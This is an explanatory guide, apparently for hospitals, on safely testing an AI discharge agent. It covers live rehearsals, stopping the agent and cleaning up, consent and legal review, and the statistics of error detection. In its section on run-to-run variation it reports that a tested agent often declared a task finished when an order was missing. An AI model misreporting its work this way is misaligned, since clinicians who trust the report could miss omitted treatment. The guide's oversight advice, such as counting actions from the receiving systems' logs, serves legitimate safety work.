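| Possible harm | Nearest documented event | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A test order reaches the real pharmacy, and staff prepare or dispense the drug | A nurse's test order for alteplase reached another hospital's pharmacy | Rehearse in a copy with no real pharmacy connection |
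| The agent reserves a real bed for a test patient, and someone waits longer in the emergency department | The false cardiac arrest call to an invented room | Use an invented ward that the live bed system does not contain |
| A real family receives a message about an invented discharge | The security officers who took a staged emergency for a real one | Deliver messages only to the organisers' phones |
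| The rehearsal draws staff away from a sick patient | Complaints from staff in Quebec | Bring participants in outside their shifts |
| Test data stays in a real record, and a doctor later acts on it | The 910 fictional patients in the University of Iowa's live EHR | Give the agent no access to real records |
| Staff ignore a genuine request because they think it is a test | The obstetrician's reluctant colleague | Agree on a phrase that always means "this is real" |

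An agent's mistake during a rehearsal could spread further than a mistake by a person practising with a fake syringe. A bed request might send a porter and a cleaner to the ward, and a discharge message might bring a relative to collect a patient who isn't leaving. Test data can also mislead software. If an invented digoxin dose remained in a real patient's record, the agent could read it weeks later and copy it into a real prescription.

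Brazil and colleagues consider the moments just after a simulation especially risky. Participants leave a simulated drug on the bench when they go to the debriefing, or rush out to a real emergency. In an agent rehearsal, they could leave a computer logged in to the copy of the EHR. A doctor might then use it to order an urgent antibiotic for a real patient and see a normal confirmation, although no pharmacy would receive the order. This is more likely if the copy contains real patients' names. The copy should have an unmistakable coloured border and log users out after a few minutes, and the safety officer should check every computer before joining the debriefing.

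### Stopping the agent and cleaning up

Anyone should be able to stop the rehearsal, including the actor, a visitor and a patient in the next bed. The organisers can agree on a phrase such as "real patient, stop", which nobody would use as part of the scenario. As soon as anyone says it, the clinicians return to their patients without having to finish an order or explain anything, and the organisers handle all the clean-up.

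Typing "stop" to the agent is not a reliable way to cut it off. It may be halfway through a task, or it may have handed work to another system that will continue without it. The engineer should instead:

1. Disable the agent's rehearsal account and the keys that let it use other software.
2. Hold any outgoing messages and orders that have not yet left.
3. Cancel tasks that the agent has scheduled for later, such as reminders.
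4. Shut down the agent and save its logs, together with those of every system it used.

Because the rehearsal account is separate, disabling it doesn't interrupt an agent already working for real patients. The engineer should practise the procedure in the copy before the first session. For example, they could cut off the agent just after it drafts the third of ten orders, then watch for ten minutes. The procedure isn't ready if a fourth order appears.

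Suppose someone stops the rehearsal at 12:12, just as the covering doctor reaches Mrs Ellis. The doctor has approved the orders for four patients and has four patients left. The organisers would expect to find these electronic entries:

| Entry | Number | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved orders | 40 | Cancel each one and confirm that the stand-in pharmacy, laboratory or clinic received the cancellation |
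| Drafts awaiting approval | 40 | Reject them so that nobody can approve them later |
| Mrs Ellis's follow-up booking | 1 | Cancel it in the test calendar and check that no reminder remains |
| Mrs Ellis's discharge message | 1 | Confirm that it reached the organisers' phone and no other number |

The organisers should be able to account for all 82. An eighty-third could be a duplicate, an unexpected action or a leak, and they need to find out which before they reset the copy. They should take the total from the receiving systems' logs, not from the agent's report.

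Physical items should also be counted. BCSN's *Pre and Post In Situ Simulation Safety Checklist* (2019) has a table for recording all equipment, infusions and drugs before and after the session, with spaces for a member of the simulation team and the unit's leader or delegate. For the Mrs Ellis rehearsal, the list would include the labelled medicine box, any printed medication list, the actor's wristband and the organisers' phone. Even if the box is empty, someone could copy the wrong dose from its label.

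If anything has reached a live system, the organisers should deal first with whatever could hurt someone soonest. For example, they should phone the pharmacy about a stray drug order before looking for the cause. They should then release real beds and appointments, and finally correct billing entries and reports. Cancelling an order is safer than deleting it, because deleting it from the EHR might leave the pharmacy's copy active. If test data has entered a real patient's record, staff should mark it as an error through the hospital's usual correction process, so that anyone who has already relied on it can see what happened.

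Some actions can't be reversed. If a message has wrongly told a daughter that her mother is coming home, a clinician should telephone her, because a second automated message may confuse her further. If a pharmacy has dispensed a drug by mistake, someone has to get it back and find out whether the patient has taken any.

Reminders may go out the morning after the rehearsal and bills at the end of the month, so the organisers should search the live systems on the day and again after each of these runs. They should search for the rehearsal account, the test patients' names and the hidden marker in their records.

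The hospital should report any leak or near miss like any other safety incident, but its reporting system may have no category for simulations. Gold Coast Health had this problem, so its simulation team records these events in its own session reports, which it sends to the hospital's safety leads. *Building an Adaptable Pediatric Intensive Care Unit Simulation Portfolio* describes a children's intensive care programme that searched the hospital's incident reports every month for harm linked to its simulations. A hospital could do the same for agent rehearsals by adding a tag to its incident form, which would also give a pharmacist who receives a puzzling digoxin order somewhere to report it.

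## Consent, privacy and the line between testing and research

A hospital that has prevented physical harm still has to decide what to tell people about its tests and when it needs their permission. The answers differ for staff who take part, patients on the ward at the time, patients whose records the agent reads in a silent trial, and the first patients whose care the agent affects. The legal rules also depend on whether a test counts as research.

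### Staff who take part

Ethics bodies sometimes allow researchers to deceive clinicians. Imperial College's research governance team and the UK's Health Research Authority approved Festor and colleagues' experiment with a fictional AI. Every physician gave written consent and was paid.

People cannot fully consent to a study while believing something false about it, but they can agree in advance that researchers will withhold or disguise something. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, exempts some brief, harmless behavioural studies. A study that misleads participants about its purpose qualifies for the exemption only if they have agreed beforehand to be misled.

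A hospital can get similar agreement by warning staff in the briefing that errors will be planted and asking them to accept this before they take part. The Imperial researchers had to make a false statement because their AI did not exist. A hospital with a real agent can describe it truthfully and conceal only which drafts are wrong.

Telling staff the truth in the debriefing, as the Imperial researchers did, is also an ethical duty. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) treats a debriefing as mandatory when a study of AI in real use involves deception. (An IRB, or institutional review board, is an American research ethics committee.) If the hospital plans more sessions, participants who have been told the truth may warn their colleagues. The organisers can ask them to keep the details private for a month, or use a different error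 next time. Either is better than delaying the disclosure, which would leave a doctor wondering for a month whether the mistake was real.

Staff also need a real choice about taking part. The Imperial physicians volunteered, but a junior doctor may find it hard to refuse an invitation from the consultant who writes their reference. Someone outside the ward's management should send the invitations and keep refusals private. A hospital may instead make a rehearsal compulsory, like a fire drill, but it should say so and not present attendance as consent. Advance warning doesn't remove the strain. Sørensen and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of staff found unannounced simulations stressful and unpleasant, although everyone knew some would take place during that period.

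A hospital's permission is separate from its staff's. Weller and colleagues had ethics approval for their study of New Zealand's NetworkZ programme, and written consent from every participating hospital and the 15 local organisers they interviewed. The reports they analysed described flaws in the system, but about 45% of the threats they followed up concerned teamwork or staff factors. In a small hospital, colleagues might recognise the team involved.

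This risk is greater in the discharge rehearsal, which has only one covering doctor, so anyone with the rota could work out who missed the digoxin dose. A silent trial creates a similar risk for doctors who never agreed to take part, because the hospital compares the agent's drafts with their orders and could use the results to rank the doctors.

Before a session, the organisers should tell participants what they will record, who will see it and when they will delete it. For the discharge rehearsal, they need the screen recording, the access log and notes on who called whom. They rarely need to film anyone's face. They can replace names with codes and delete the recordings once they have agreed on what happened.

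Participants should also know whether the hospital is judging them. Sørensen and colleagues distinguish training from assessment and warn that some people feel less safe when assessed. A catch rate measures the hospital's safeguards, but it is calculated from individuals' successes and mistakes. The hospital should therefore promise in writing to keep the results out of appraisals, pay decisions and disciplinary files, and to give managers only combined figures.

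That promise has limits, and staff should hear them beforehand. A hospital can't bind a court or a professional regulator, and it can't ignore an immediate danger to patients, such as a participant who arrives drunk. Missing a planted error should never count as one, because the organisers designed the error to be easy to miss.

### Patients nearby

Patients in the bay next to a simulation are not taking part, so the hospital doesn't normally need their consent. But they may see or hear the exercise, and it may delay their care. For *In situ simulation training in emergency departments* (2015), Yates, Webster and colleagues showed 15 New Zealand emergency patients a video of a staged cardiac arrest and then interviewed them. Most considered such training useful and necessary, though some reacted emotionally to the video. They wanted to know when simulations were happening and what they might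 see and hear. Most said they would wait about 30 minutes longer for a doctor if their problem wasn't urgent.

A larger survey suggests that patients' tolerance has limits. Rogan, Watt and colleagues (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, asked 827 people in a Florida emergency waiting room how much longer they would wait during seven hypothetical events, two of them simulations and five of them real emergencies. About two in five would accept more than 40 extra minutes for each simulation. Between 71% and 80% would do so for four of the emergencies, and 47% for the fifth, a patient with psychosis who needed sedation.

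In Rogan and colleagues' study, roughly three in five patients chose an additional wait of 40 minutes or less for a simulation, and about a third chose no more than 20. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that most patients would wait up to an additional hour. Both studies also asked about hypothetical delays for staff training, and patients might accept less delay for a software test.

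A discharge rehearsal should cause little delay if its participants come in outside their shifts, and it looks much less alarming than a staged cardiac arrest. A short notice, which a nurse also explains aloud, is probably enough:

"From 11:50 to 12:45, staff at the main desk are testing a computer program with an actor who is playing a patient. The program is not involved in your care. Please use your call bell as usual, and ask the nurse in charge if you have questions or concerns."

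Nearby patients also have a right to privacy. A camera pointed at the approval screen is less intrusive than one that covers the whole bay. An open microphone could record a real patient's diagnosis. Vendor observers should sign the same confidentiality agreement as other visitors who might overhear patients, and should stay away from real bedsides.

### When a test becomes research

Under the Common Rule, research means a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The rule covers research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, and many hospitals apply it more widely. A rehearsal to check whether one ward can safely use its agent is usually quality improvement rather than research. If the organisers randomly assign 20 doctors to two approval screens to learn which design works better in hospitals generally, they are doing research, even though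 the doctors' task is almost the same. Planning to publish the results does not by itself make a project research.

Hospitals have classified quite different AI projects as quality improvement rather than research. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a three-month pilot in Hawaii of an AI tool that writes notes on real patient visits. Research officials at the health system exempted the pilot from IRB review as quality improvement. The 80 clinicians volunteered but did not have to sign consent forms.

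The University of Wisconsin's health system took a similar route with software that screens hospital patients for opioid misuse. According to *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support*, the IRB found that the study qualified for an exemption, as part of a wider quality improvement project, and for a waiver of consent. Several hospital committees, including those for inpatient operations and decision support, still had to approve the software before deployment. In the British chest X-ray project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team could run its silent trial as a "service evaluation" because the trial did not affect patients' care.

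These classifications are defensible, but all three teams published their results, presumably so that others could learn from them. The boundary between testing and research leaves room for judgement, and a project leader who wants to start next week has an incentive to choose whichever classification allows it. Someone independent of the project should decide which applies, in writing, before the first session. If the organisers later decide to compare groups of staff or add a research question, they should ask for a new decision.

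Another approach is to base the level of review on how much the AI can affect people. Eto and colleagues propose three stages. In the first, developers train the AI on existing data. In the second, people examine its outputs but don't use them for real decisions. In the third, the outputs influence real decisions. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, apply these stages to surgical AI. They expect that silent trials (the second stage) will usually qualify for expedited review, without the full committee, and that live use will need full committee review.

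A live rehearsal fits best in the second stage, because staff respond to the agent but its outputs affect no real patient. An agent that messages patients is in the third stage, even if the hospital calls the launch a pilot. Eto and colleagues report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted their framework. Their evidence that it works is mainly favourable feedback from reviewers, so nobody yet knows whether it protects participants better.

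*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* also bases review on risk. Its example is Consent-GPT, a chatbot that would guide patients through consent for surgery. Because this use is new and carries moderate risk, the hospital would need approval from its research ethics committee before using the chatbot with patients. The surgeon would review every patient's consent at first, and later perhaps only the difficult cases. A discharge agent that sends messages that no one has checked carries at least comparable risk, so a hospital would do well to seek ethics review even if it regards the launch as quality improvement.

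### Privacy and device rules in the United States

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, makes a similar distinction. A hospital may use identifiable records for its own quality improvement without asking each patient, as long as the main purpose isn't to produce generalisable knowledge. To use records for research, it generally needs the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an IRB or privacy board, unless it has removed the identifying details.

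In a silent trial, the agent may send records to a vendor's computers, so the hospital also needs a contract that limits what the vendor may do with them. Longo and colleagues recommend a security review before the AI receives any patient data, and written details of how long the vendor keeps data and how it handles breaches. The contract should also cover the agent's logs, which may contain long extracts from patients' records, and state whether the vendor may use those logs to train other models.

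If the project is research under the Common Rule, an IRB can waive consent. *Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials*, a review of trials that use EHR data, lists three main conditions: the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and asking for consent is impracticable. Even with a waiver, researchers can tell patients about the study and perhaps let them opt out.

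The FDA has separate rules for studies of medical devices, which can include software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software for clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information such as test results, discharge summaries or guidelines.
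3. It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, is not legally binding, and it considers each function of a product separately. For the discharge agent, the likely results are:

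| What the agent does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Gathers care instructions, medication needs and follow-up plans for the doctor who prepares the discharge papers | Not a device function if the doctor can review the basis; the FDA gives a very similar example |
| Drafts one specific digoxin dose for the doctor | Uncertain; the FDA says it won't enforce device rules on a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
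| Books a clinic visit | Probably administrative, so not a device function |
| Tells the patient what dose to take | Probably a device function if the advice comes from the agent, because the exclusion covers only advice to clinicians |

The order of events matters for the last row. In the rehearsal, the agent sends Mrs Ellis her instructions before the doctor reaches her orders, so the hospital would find it hard to argue that the agent is only passing on the doctor's advice. Sending the message after approval would strengthen that argument and be safer. Under separate policies for patient-facing software, the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for some lower-risk products.

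The fourth condition also matters on a busy ward. The FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review when a decision is critical and urgent. Discharge orders are seldom that urgent, but the covering doctor may have only seconds for each draft. The legal test concerns the software's intended use, so a long queue wouldn't necessarily make the agent a device. But if the agent's legal status depends on a doctor's independent review, the hospital should check whether that review happens.

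If part of the agent is an unapproved device, a study of its safety or effectiveness in patients may come under the FDA's device-study rules. A study that poses a significant risk needs approval from both the FDA and an IRB. An IRB can usually approve a study of a lower-risk device without an application to the FDA. Since January 2024, IRBs have been able to waive consent for FDA-regulated studies that pose no more than minimal risk. A study can fall short of "significant risk" and still pose too much risk for this waiver.

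### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act cover the testing of high-risk AI in real-world conditions. Article 60 requires the developer to have an approved test plan and to be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent, and the developer must tell them how to request such a reversal. The Act's definition of real-world testing excludes simulated environments, so a rehearsal with an invented patient in a copy of the EHR probably falls outside these articles, but the exclusion does not cover early live use.

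Article 60 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to a list of high-risk uses that includes sorting emergency patients by urgency. Preparing discharges is not obviously on the list. Medical devices have their own testing rules instead. Most devices need a CE mark for sale in the EU. If the agent is a device without one, a study of its safety or performance in patients is normally a clinical investigation under the Medical Device Regulation, with ethics review and informed consent.

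Under the AI Act, medical software is generally high-risk only if it is a device that an outside body must assess before sale. Longo and colleagues apply the label too broadly, to tools that analyse patient data to support clinical decisions. The duties they list for high-risk tools include continuous risk management, detailed logs and a way for clinicians to override the AI.

The 2024 text of the AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for rules on the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for rules on AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates and extending Article 60 to such products, so a hospital should check the current consolidated Act before it plans a live test. Regardless of the AI Act, a hospital needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to use patients' records, but that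 basis doesn't have to be consent.

In England, health software must meet clinical safety standards whether or not its testing counts as research. DCB0129 applies to the developer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Under DCB0160, the hospital keeps a log of hazards and prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The chest X-ray team used its silent trial to help prepare a safety case, and a hospital could also use the findings of a live rehearsal for this.

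Research in the National Health Service (NHS) normally needs approval from the Health Research Authority (HRA). To distinguish research from service evaluation, the HRA asks whether a study randomises people, departs from accepted standards of care or aims to produce generalisable findings. Research that involves staff only because of their jobs, like the Imperial experiment, usually needs HRA approval but not review by an NHS ethics committee. People outside the care team generally need separate legal permission to access identifiable records without patients' consent. Researchers may also need to notify the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, of a device study.

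### Whether patients should have to agree

One argument for running silent trials without individual consent is that they carry little risk, which Melissa McCradden of Adelaide University also emphasises. Asking every patient for consent would take staff time, and patients who agree may differ from those who refuse or are too ill to answer. The hospital could then test the agent on an unusually healthy group and miss errors that affect its sickest patients.

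Seeking consent can reduce privacy. *Registered nurse effect on long length of stay*, a non-AI study of hospital records, covered 2,274 patients and 11,448 members of their care teams. The researchers had only de-identified data, so to ask for consent they would have needed everyone's identity, which would have increased the study's main risk.

People can have a legitimate interest in how others use their records even if nothing harmful happens. Some patients would object to a commercial vendor reading notes about their mental health, even if its computers were secure. A hospital that can't easily obtain consent should still tell patients about the testing, since it can put up a notice or add a line to its admission letter. In AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials*, a research group at Mass General Brigham argues that disclosure should be the minimum whenever an AI trial uses patients'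 data and may affect clinical decisions, even if an IRB has waived consent. A purely silent trial doesn't affect decisions, but the same reasoning about trust applies.

For a silent trial, a clear notice with an opt-out where practicable seems a reasonable compromise. It adds little burden, and patients who care strongly can refuse. If many do, the hospital learns something important about its plans. However, notices are a weak protection if nobody reads them, and an opt-out brings back some of the bias that a waiver avoids.

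Early live use is harder to justify without asking patients for consent. Still, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* reports that the IRBs of all four hospitals in a Korean trial independently waived consent. The researchers had argued that the AI only adds optional recommendations to standard care, that patients keep their access to that care, and that asking every inpatient for consent would be impractical and could bias the results.

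The first of these reasons does not apply to the discharge agent, which books visits and sends messages without a clinician's approval. Even the orders that a doctor approves may pose more than minimal risk, because physicians missed many faulty drafts in the experiments on patient messages.

A stronger argument for a waiver is that consent rules can discourage careful testing. A hospital may be able to switch on a new agent as routine software without asking anyone, but need every patient's consent to study the same agent properly. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a group of bioethicists made the related argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that current practices often overprotect patients from research that has little effect on what matters to them, and sometimes underprotect them from medical errors.

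But these bioethicists were discussing studies in hospitals with strong ethical oversight, comparing widely used treatments that doctors believe are safe and effective. A new agent has no such record. If research rules are stricter than those for routine software, the hospital can remove the perverse incentive by telling patients about the agent in both cases.

Consent is also feasible in at least some low-risk studies. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* examined 114 AI trials with available consent documents and rated 62 of them as low risk. Because the sample included only trials with these documents, it can't show how often researchers ask for consent. Patients may disagree about whether consent is needed. In interviews for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, a study in Northern Ireland, researchers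 recorded views both for and against requiring patients' consent to AI in their care.

A hospital can ask its own patients before deciding whether to waive consent. An IRB in Ohio required this for a trial of a phone app meant to bring bystanders to people in cardiac arrest, who can't consent at the time. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial* reports that fewer than 4% of the 187 responses to an online survey raised concerns about the waiver. Patients might well be more concerned about an AI that handles their prescriptions, which is a good reason to ask them.

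On the invented ward, letting each patient choose would add little work. If one patient in ten refused the agent, staff would prepare, on average, fewer than one of the eight daily discharges by hand, which would also keep them in practice for an outage. A nurse could say, "We are trying out a computer program that drafts your discharge orders and sends you a message with instructions. A doctor checks the orders, but nobody checks the message before it goes out. If the message doesn't match your medicine box, please ring us before taking anything. We can also prepare your discharge without the program." If the patient is confused or too ill to decide, staff should speak to whoever can legally decide for them.

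For a formal study, this conversation would not replace any consent form that the law or the ethics committee requires. Longo and colleagues recommend also telling patients how well the AI has performed and how it is known to fail. Patients also have to be free to decline, so a patient who does should not have to wait until evening to go home.

### Arrangements for the discharge agent

The table assumes that the agent's legal status is clear and that the hospital's own reviewers confirm each classification. Local law may require more.

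| Stage | People affected | Likely review | Consent or notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test on invented records | None | Security and technical review | None needed |
| Bench test on stored patient records | Patients in the records | Privacy review; ethics review if it is research | General notice; consent or a waiver if research rules require it |
| Silent trial | Current patients, and clinicians whose orders the hospital compares with the drafts | Privacy and security review, a decision on device status, and often expedited ethics review if it is research | Notice to patients, with an opt-out where practicable; notice to clinicians and a ban on ranking them |
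| Live rehearsal to improve one ward | Participating staff and nearby patients | Quality improvement and safety review, with a written decision that it isn't research | Staff agree to possible planted errors and recordings, and learn the truth the same day; notice to nearby patients |
| Live rehearsal as a research study | Participating staff and nearby patients | Ethics review or a formal exemption; HRA approval in the NHS | Written consent from staff unless reviewers waive it, with a full debriefing; notice to nearby patients |
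| Supervised live use as routine care | The first patients and the staff who check the agent | Clinical safety approval and a check on device status; ethics advice is sensible | Tell each patient and offer a discharge without the agent; train staff and tell them what the hospital monitors |
| Supervised live use as a research study | The first patients, any comparison group and staff | Full ethics review, plus device-study approval where it applies | Individual consent unless the law allows a waiver and reviewers grant one; tell patients even then |

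## How many runs are needed and what a clean result shows

The number of runs a hospital needs to test its agent depends mainly on how often the fault occurs. A handful of runs will probably expose a fault that appears half the time, but dozens might not expose one that appears in one run in 500.

### The chance of seeing a fault

Suppose a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, and no run affects another. Each run misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

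chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10%, ten runs give a 65% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%. The table shows how many runs are needed at other rates, and how much staff time they would take if every run were a live rehearsal, using the earlier estimate of almost 16 hours each.

| How often the fault appears | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Staff hours as live rehearsals |
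|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 5 | 80 |
| 1 run in 10 | 29 | 460 |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 | 4,700 |
| 1 run in 500 | 1,497 | 24,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 29,956 | 470,000 |

Even 29 rehearsals would be a lot for one ward. Bentley and colleagues took two years to run 74 short simulations across a whole hospital. The newborn unit in *A Neonatal Intensive Care Unit’s Experience with Implementing an In-Situ Simulation* planned 24 for 2019 but ran only 15, mainly because it was too full of patients. At that pace, 29 would take almost two years.

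Computers can run far more trials. One full pass of *CHI-Bench*, the test of healthcare administration tasks, has 6,750. Automated runs are therefore the practical way to look for rare errors, as long as the test cases include the conditions that cause them and someone has written a reliable check for the result.

In a live rehearsal, the organisers stage the error, so they do not have to wait for a rare one to occur. Many flaws in the ward's response are also common. If nobody on the ward knows how to correct a message the agent has sent, the first rehearsal will probably reveal it.

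### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the hospital runs 60 rehearsals with one planted error each, and staff catch all 60. They might still miss some errors in future. To find out how many, we can ask how high the miss rate could be before 60 catches in a row became very unlikely, meaning a chance of 5% or less:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

There is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The equation then becomes n × p = 3, or:

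upper limit = 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which gives 5% for 60 runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require companies to use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial.

Staff who caught 60 out of 60 errors may miss far fewer than one in 20, but 60 runs can't confirm that, so the limit is not an estimate of their actual miss rate. A hospital that wants more confidence has to accept a higher limit or do more runs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version of the calculation for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit after 60 clean runs is 7.4%.

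A clean result is also weaker evidence if the observers overlook misses. If they overlook half, for example because nobody checks what the message to the patient said, the limit doubles to about 10%.

### Why repeat runs with one team count for less

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, but runs with the same team are not. A pharmacist who always compares a digoxin dose with the latest kidney result will probably catch the error in all five of the team's sessions, and those five catches are mostly evidence about one pharmacist. The team also learns from each debriefing, so its fifth session is a poor guide to how new staff would do.

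Statisticians describe this similarity with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between teams. At 0, two runs by one team are no more alike than runs by different teams. At 1, all of a team's runs turn out the same. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, where *m* is the number of runs per team:

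design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. If 12 teams do five runs each and the ICC is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 60 runs are then equivalent to about 33 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 5% to about 9%.

The ICC of 0.2 is an assumption, because nobody appears to have measured one for teams checking an agent. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs between 0 and 0.2 but notes a very wide range. The hospital can't calculate its own from a clean result, because 60 identical outcomes contain no variation to split between and within teams. The worst case is an ICC of 1, where measuring a group more than once has no advantage, according to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*. The 60 runs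 would then count as 12, and the limit would be 22%.

Rehearsing with new participants therefore provides more evidence than repeating sessions with the same ones. With an ICC of 0.2, 33 teams that each rehearse once provide about as much evidence as 12 teams that each rehearse five times, with 27 fewer rehearsals, saving the hospital more than 400 hours of staff time. Few wards could assemble 33 completely separate teams. If the main question is whether the covering doctor catches the error, it makes sense to use a new doctor for each rehearsal and let the clerk take part more than once.

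### Joining the error rate to the catch rate

A silent trial can estimate how often the agent makes a harmful error, and rehearsals can estimate how often staff catch one. Together they give the number that pass the doctor:

harmful errors passed per day = orders per day × harmful errors per order × share missed

On the invented ward, the agent drafts 80 orders a day, and one in 100 is assumed, as before, to be wrong in some way. If a fifth of those wrong orders are harmful, one order in 500 contains a harmful error. That is 0.16 harmful errors a day, or about one every six days.

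| Share the doctor misses | Harmful errors passed per day | One passes about every |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.027 | 37 days |
| 40% | 0.064 | 16 days |

The 17% comes from the intensive care physicians at Imperial College, who stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. The number of orders, the error rate and the 40%, which represents a less favourable case, are assumptions. Physicians could miss more than in either row. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians in Biro and colleagues' message study caught only about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual mistakes. At those rates, a harmful order would pass every eight or nine days.

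These orders have passed the doctor, but a pharmacist or nurse may still stop them before they reach a patient. The hospital should be careful about reducing the count by a separate catch rate for each later check, because a pharmacist who sees the same screen as the doctor, or who trusts the doctor's signature, is likely to miss the same errors.

The errors would also come at irregular intervals. Even if one gets past the checks every 37 days on average, the ward has a 44% chance of having none in its first 30 days. A first month without any is therefore weak evidence that the checks work.

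Realistic amounts of testing give a very uncertain estimate of how often a harmful error will get past doctors. Suppose a four-week silent trial finds 4 harmful errors in 2,240 drafts, and doctors catch 8 of 10 planted errors in rehearsals. The best estimate is that one harmful error gets past them every 35 days. But the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1 in 2,050 to 1 in 220, and the interval for the catch rate runs from 44% to 97%. The time between missed errors would range from five days, with both rates at the worst ends of their intervals, to nearly three years, with both at the best. Both extremes are unlikely, but the hospital shouldn't present the 35-day figure to its board as a measurement.

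### Why planted errors may overstate the catch rate

People tend to miss things they rarely find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this by adding 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the added ones. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six.

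The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap. But laboratory experiments on visual search show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in a tenth and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth.

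At Imperial, one recommendation in three was unsafe, but the covering doctor might see one harmful order in 500. If the miss rate rose in the same proportion as in the mammogram study, it would go from 17% to about 43%. Reading orders is different from searching an image, so this is a rough estimate at best, but it makes the assumed 40% look reasonable.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour the hospital is trying to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that rarely appeared among Ls. They found more of these rare Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 trials that always contained a T and revealed it afterwards. Further experiments suggested that the added trials made the target seem more common and helped mainly with targets that looked like the planted ones. So planted dose errors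 may make a doctor better at spotting wrong doses but no better at noticing a missing referral.

A hospital could use this effect after deployment, much as airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. But during testing, it is another reason to plant only one error per session.

### When the same case produces different orders

The agent is another source of variation, because language models choose their output partly at random. *Same Patient, Different Order* tested two small models on 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, running each task with identical inputs five times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls the amount of randomness. At the higher temperature, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks, and it did not produce the same set of orders all five times in any of them. In 26 tasks, it placed an order on some runs and no order on others.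 In 28, a medical code, recorded value or dose changed between runs.

Much of this didn't show in the scores, since in 22 of the 43 tasks the benchmark recorded the same failure every time although the agent had failed in different ways. In tasks where an order appeared in some runs but not others, the agent had usually declared itself finished when the order was missing (61 of 72 runs). These rates don't apply to larger commercial models, and when a model passed a task all five times, its orders never differed clinically. But a hospital can't assume that its own agent is consistent without checking. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee consistency, since the models' text still varied when the server was handling other requests.

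Stronger agents also vary from run to run. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), an agent's overall score barely changed over five runs, yet between 15% and 19% of individual questions received different scores. In *PhysicianBench*, the best agents in May completed 46% of tasks, but they completed only 28% reliably over repeated attempts.

Some variation between runs is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models on 19 office tasks, ten times each. The models mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied details such as search terms and date formats. Those differences did not predict failure, but choosing different tools did. In a prescription, however, the details include the dose, so a hospital comparing repeated runs should ignore the wording and check whether the patient, drug, dose, timing and destination stay the same.

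Repeated runs of one case, like repeated sessions with one team, tend to give similar results, so each adds less information than an independent run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports ICCs of 0.30 to 0.77 for agents repeating general multi-step tasks. At those values, running 12 discharge cases five times each would produce 60 runs but count as only 15 to 27 independent ones. New cases are better than repeats for finding new faults, though repeats are useful for measuring consistency.

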